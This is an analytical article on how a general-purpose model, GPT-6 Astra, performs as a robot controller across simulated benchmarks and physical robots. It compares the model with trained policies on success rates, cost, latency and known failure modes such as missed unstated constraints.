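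OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports "substantial improvements in understanding user intent". The alignment tests in the system card include coding tasks, a broken search tool and simulated office work, so they are weak evidence about how the model interprets a request to move a full cup.

### Painting the Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known demonstration came from Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Simonian gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a reference image, and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra reviewed a picture of each attempt and adjusted the brush's position and pressure for the next. The lines wobbled at first, but the towers and cables grew clearer. Williams reports five attempts, while Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports four.

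The painting had no baseline and no criterion for success, and a painted bridge is still recognizable if a brushstroke lands slightly off. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports more informative results from two tests. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

### From camera pictures to gripper positions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, published their whole interface. Their tests use RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and each turn works as follows:

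1. The software sends Astra the instruction, pictures from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the positions of both grippers, and the number of steps left.
2. Astra replies with one command, which gives a target in meters and degrees for one or both grippers and can also open or close them.
3. Conventional software with no learned parts rejects unreachable targets, calculates the joint angles and carries out the movement.
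4. Astra receives new pictures and a note of how far the gripper ended up from its target.

Suppose a pair of scissors lies 30 cm to the right of the robot's center, and Astra estimates 26 cm from the pictures. The gripper moves to exactly 26 cm, so the note contains no error. But the wrist camera shows the scissors 4 cm further right, and Astra can correct its next command. It receives no depth measurements or object coordinates, so it has to find such mistakes in the camera images.

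The policy is π(a_t | H_t, ℓ), where H_t is the history of observations, commands and results. The testers never change Astra's weights, so there is no behavior-cloning loss.

The surrounding software gives Astra some help. The prompt describes the robot's geometry, advises using an idle wrist camera to look around, and describes each task and its scoring rules. The rules for picking up a named object, for example, require lifting it at least 10 cm. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Astra can also check with the simulator whether the task is complete before it stops. A person at home wouldn't supply scoring rules or a way to check completion. But the software isn't enough by itself, since the older GPT-5.5 succeeded only 0.88% of the time with the same interface and prompts.

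### Better at choosing than at handling

Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task, 2,100 attempts in all. It had a higher average success rate than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. The table compares it with DM0.5, the best of those policies.

| RoboDojo tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Changed objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
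| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra arranged blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no trained policy exceeded 4.7%. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did in 59.3% of attempts. The comparison on open-ended tasks somewhat favors Astra, because RoboDojo has no demonstrations of those tasks for the policies to learn from and the policies didn't receive the task descriptions.

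The formula for an ideal VLA separated finding the object from moving it, and Astra is much better at finding objects than at moving them. *VICTR* (2026) reports the same pattern in a pilot study on an unfamiliar two-armed robot, where Astra always identified the right objects and their roles but often chose poor grasps or heights.

### The same scene with a different request

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ManipScope*, ran a counterfactual test in ten simulated scenes, each with several candidate objects. They replayed each scene from the same starting state once per object, naming a different object each time. A system passed only if the first object it moved at least 5 cm was the named one every time.

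A system that always picks the same object cannot pass. A system that picks at random passes 1 time in 4 with two candidate objects and 1 time in 27 with three, averaging 16% over these scenes. A GPT-6 agent passed in 44 of 50 starting states. Ten trained policies passed in 39 of 1,000 (3.9%), and in 68% of the states they moved the same object regardless of the instruction.

This is strong evidence that the GPT-6 agent doesn't follow the habit rule. It is weaker evidence against trained policies in general, because the block tasks these policies learned from never required them to use the instruction to tell one object from another. Even so, π0.5 passed in 6 of 10 states in a scene with three colors, and another policy, LingBot-VA, passed in all 10.

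Li and colleagues also tested five general-purpose models on all 48 ManipScope scenes, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Success | Minutes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.4% | 12.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 75.7% | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.8% | 13.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29.5% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.4% | 33.4 |

The best of the trained policies scored 42.3% on the same attempts. Models from developers other than OpenAI can therefore control robots too, but being recent doesn't guarantee that a model can.

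This ability is also new. In July, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave earlier models control of several robot bodies in *Claude plays robotics*. Zhang and colleagues report that none of those models completed more than 5.5% of the LIBERO tasks. In January, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reported 84.9% on LIBERO for a Claude agent, but that agent could read the simulator's internal state, so it didn't have to find the objects in a picture.

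### Do recorded movements come back through the prompt?

Zhang and colleagues disrupted eight picking tasks that Astra could do. When they reversed the robot's coordinate axes, Astra still succeeded in four. When they displaced every movement by a random amount, 10 cm on average, it succeeded in three. A fixed sequence of commands would almost certainly fail under either change, so Astra must sometimes correct its movements from what it sees. In one attempt with reversed axes, it wrote that it had confused forward and back.

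Many of the highest scores, however, come from tests in which Astra also receives demonstrations. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra studied a benchmark's training data beforehand and wrote a package of notes, reference movements and code. With these packages and up to ten times the usual number of steps, it scored above 95% on a group of LIBERO tests that includes LIBERO-PRO, where π0.5 often reached for an object's old position. The LIBERO-PRO package held mostly written strategies, so Astra probably did not succeed there by copying movements. The packages for other benchmarks contain recorded trajectories, and they help less as the test tasks differ more from the recordings.

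Demonstrations can also lower success rates. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one example from a different layout, success fell from 22.9% to 17.9%, and a written version of the example lowered it to 12.9%. They suggest that Astra may have carried over positions from the example, though they didn't isolate the cause. If so, this is another case of repeating a memorized movement, but from the prompt instead of the weights. Zhou and colleagues found that showing only the first and last frames of a demonstration lowered success on five LIBERO-Plus tasks from 64% to 46%. Adding the intermediate frames, the recorded movement and a description of each step raised it to 86%.

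### On physical robots

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports trials on eight physical robots, in which Astra received written information about each robot but no demonstrations. Astra moved rigid objects successfully in 17 of 18 trials, folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one arm, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Zhou and colleagues ran five tasks on another robot, and Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 trials without a demonstration and 20 of 25 with one. In one trial, it knocked over the shelf it was supposed to rearrange. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests after unsafe movements damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

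*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a more favorable result from tests at Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. The robot had to put a named object into the correct one of two containers. Astra succeeded in 90% of 20 fixed scenes, compared with 30% for a classical system that detects objects, builds a 3D model and plans a path. Astra had also written the classical system, so the test compares two ways of using the same model and provides little evidence about trained policies. When Astra could only choose from preset motions, its success rate was 25% on an easier test with one object and one container.

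### Minutes of thought for seconds of movement

Toloka paid about $5 per attempt. Huxiu describes a run in which putting a pen into a holder took four hours and cost $55. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the Galbot Team, used 1.132 billion tokens for 50 RoboDojo attempts, or about 23 million each. In its walking test, 30 seconds of movement required 250 model calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. The simulator paused the physics during each call, but a real robot would have fallen over.

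GPT-6.2 Astra's shorter times suggest that some of this delay will disappear quickly. Another option is to let a trained policy propose the movements. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested this on RoboDojo with the policy π0.5, which succeeded 6.9% of the time alone, compared with 15.6% for Astra alone. When Astra only set subgoals and π0.5 carried them out unsupervised, the rate was 5.8%. It rose to 25.8% when Astra reviewed π0.5's movements four at a time and could change or reject them. Interpreting the request well evidently helps little if the policy that moves the arm doesn't act on that interpretation.

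### Which known failures researchers have tested

| Failure found in trained policies | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|
| Doing the scene's usual task | Tested directly in simulation, and rare |
| Reaching for an object's old position | Partly tested, mostly with extra help in the prompt |
| Failing when the request is reworded | Partly tested, mixed with other changes |
| Obeying requests with false premises | No test in these studies |
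| Guessing when a request is ambiguous | No test in these studies |
| Following an irrelevant remark | No test in these studies |
| Overlooking an unstated constraint | A few simulated household runs, with clear failures |

The evidence on how Astra handles reworded instructions comes from LIBERO-Plus, which also varies the lighting, cameras and layout. Astra scored 83.5% on LIBERO-Plus with demonstrations in its prompt, about the same as π0.5. The Decoder describes a related system, CaP-Agent0, in which a general model writes the robot's code. CaP-Agent0's developers found it much more robust than π0.5 to reworded instructions.

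The general-purpose planners that Yeke and colleagues tested seldom questioned requests for objects that weren't there, such as a mug. Astra might question them, given its command of language, but that is a guess. Most of Astra's robot tests also score only completion, so they give it no credit for asking a good question.

The household runs took place in a simulated apartment where time kept passing while Astra reasoned. In one run, it opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, turned to carrying fruit, and left the door open for almost eight minutes. In another, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on about 90 seconds too long and the egg charred. Astra surely has the knowledge that refrigerators should be closed, but it didn't apply it while busy with another task, and the request hadn't mentioned the door.

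Engineers have fewer ways to correct such an error than with a trained policy. If SIMA misunderstood "food", its developers could look up how players had used the word and collect better recordings. A robot company that uses Astra can't inspect the data behind the model's interpretation of "tidy up". The company can add a rule to the prompt, which is quick and needs no demonstrations, but someone has to think of the rule beforehand.

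### The four questions for GPT-6 Astra

The user gives the model a request in ordinary language. In the tests, researchers add a description of the robot, and often scoring rules, written advice or demonstrations.

Astra learned what the words in an instruction mean from general training on undisclosed data, including the later training that shapes how it responds to users. It uses recordings of the particular robot only when someone puts them in the prompt.

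In the evaluations, a simulator or a person determines whether Astra succeeded, but Astra also has to assess its own progress, and it makes mistakes. In one RoboDojo task, a mug's handle overlapped a peg in the picture, so Astra concluded that the mug was hanging on the peg, but the mug ended up on the table.

The request still doesn't specify how to do the task or what else to take care of while doing it. In one benchmark task, the instruction is to put three condiments in a box. The checker also requires the soy sauce and vinegar bottles to be upright, which the instruction doesn't mention. Astra might infer this from knowing that bottles can leak, but it can't tell from the request whether this user would care.
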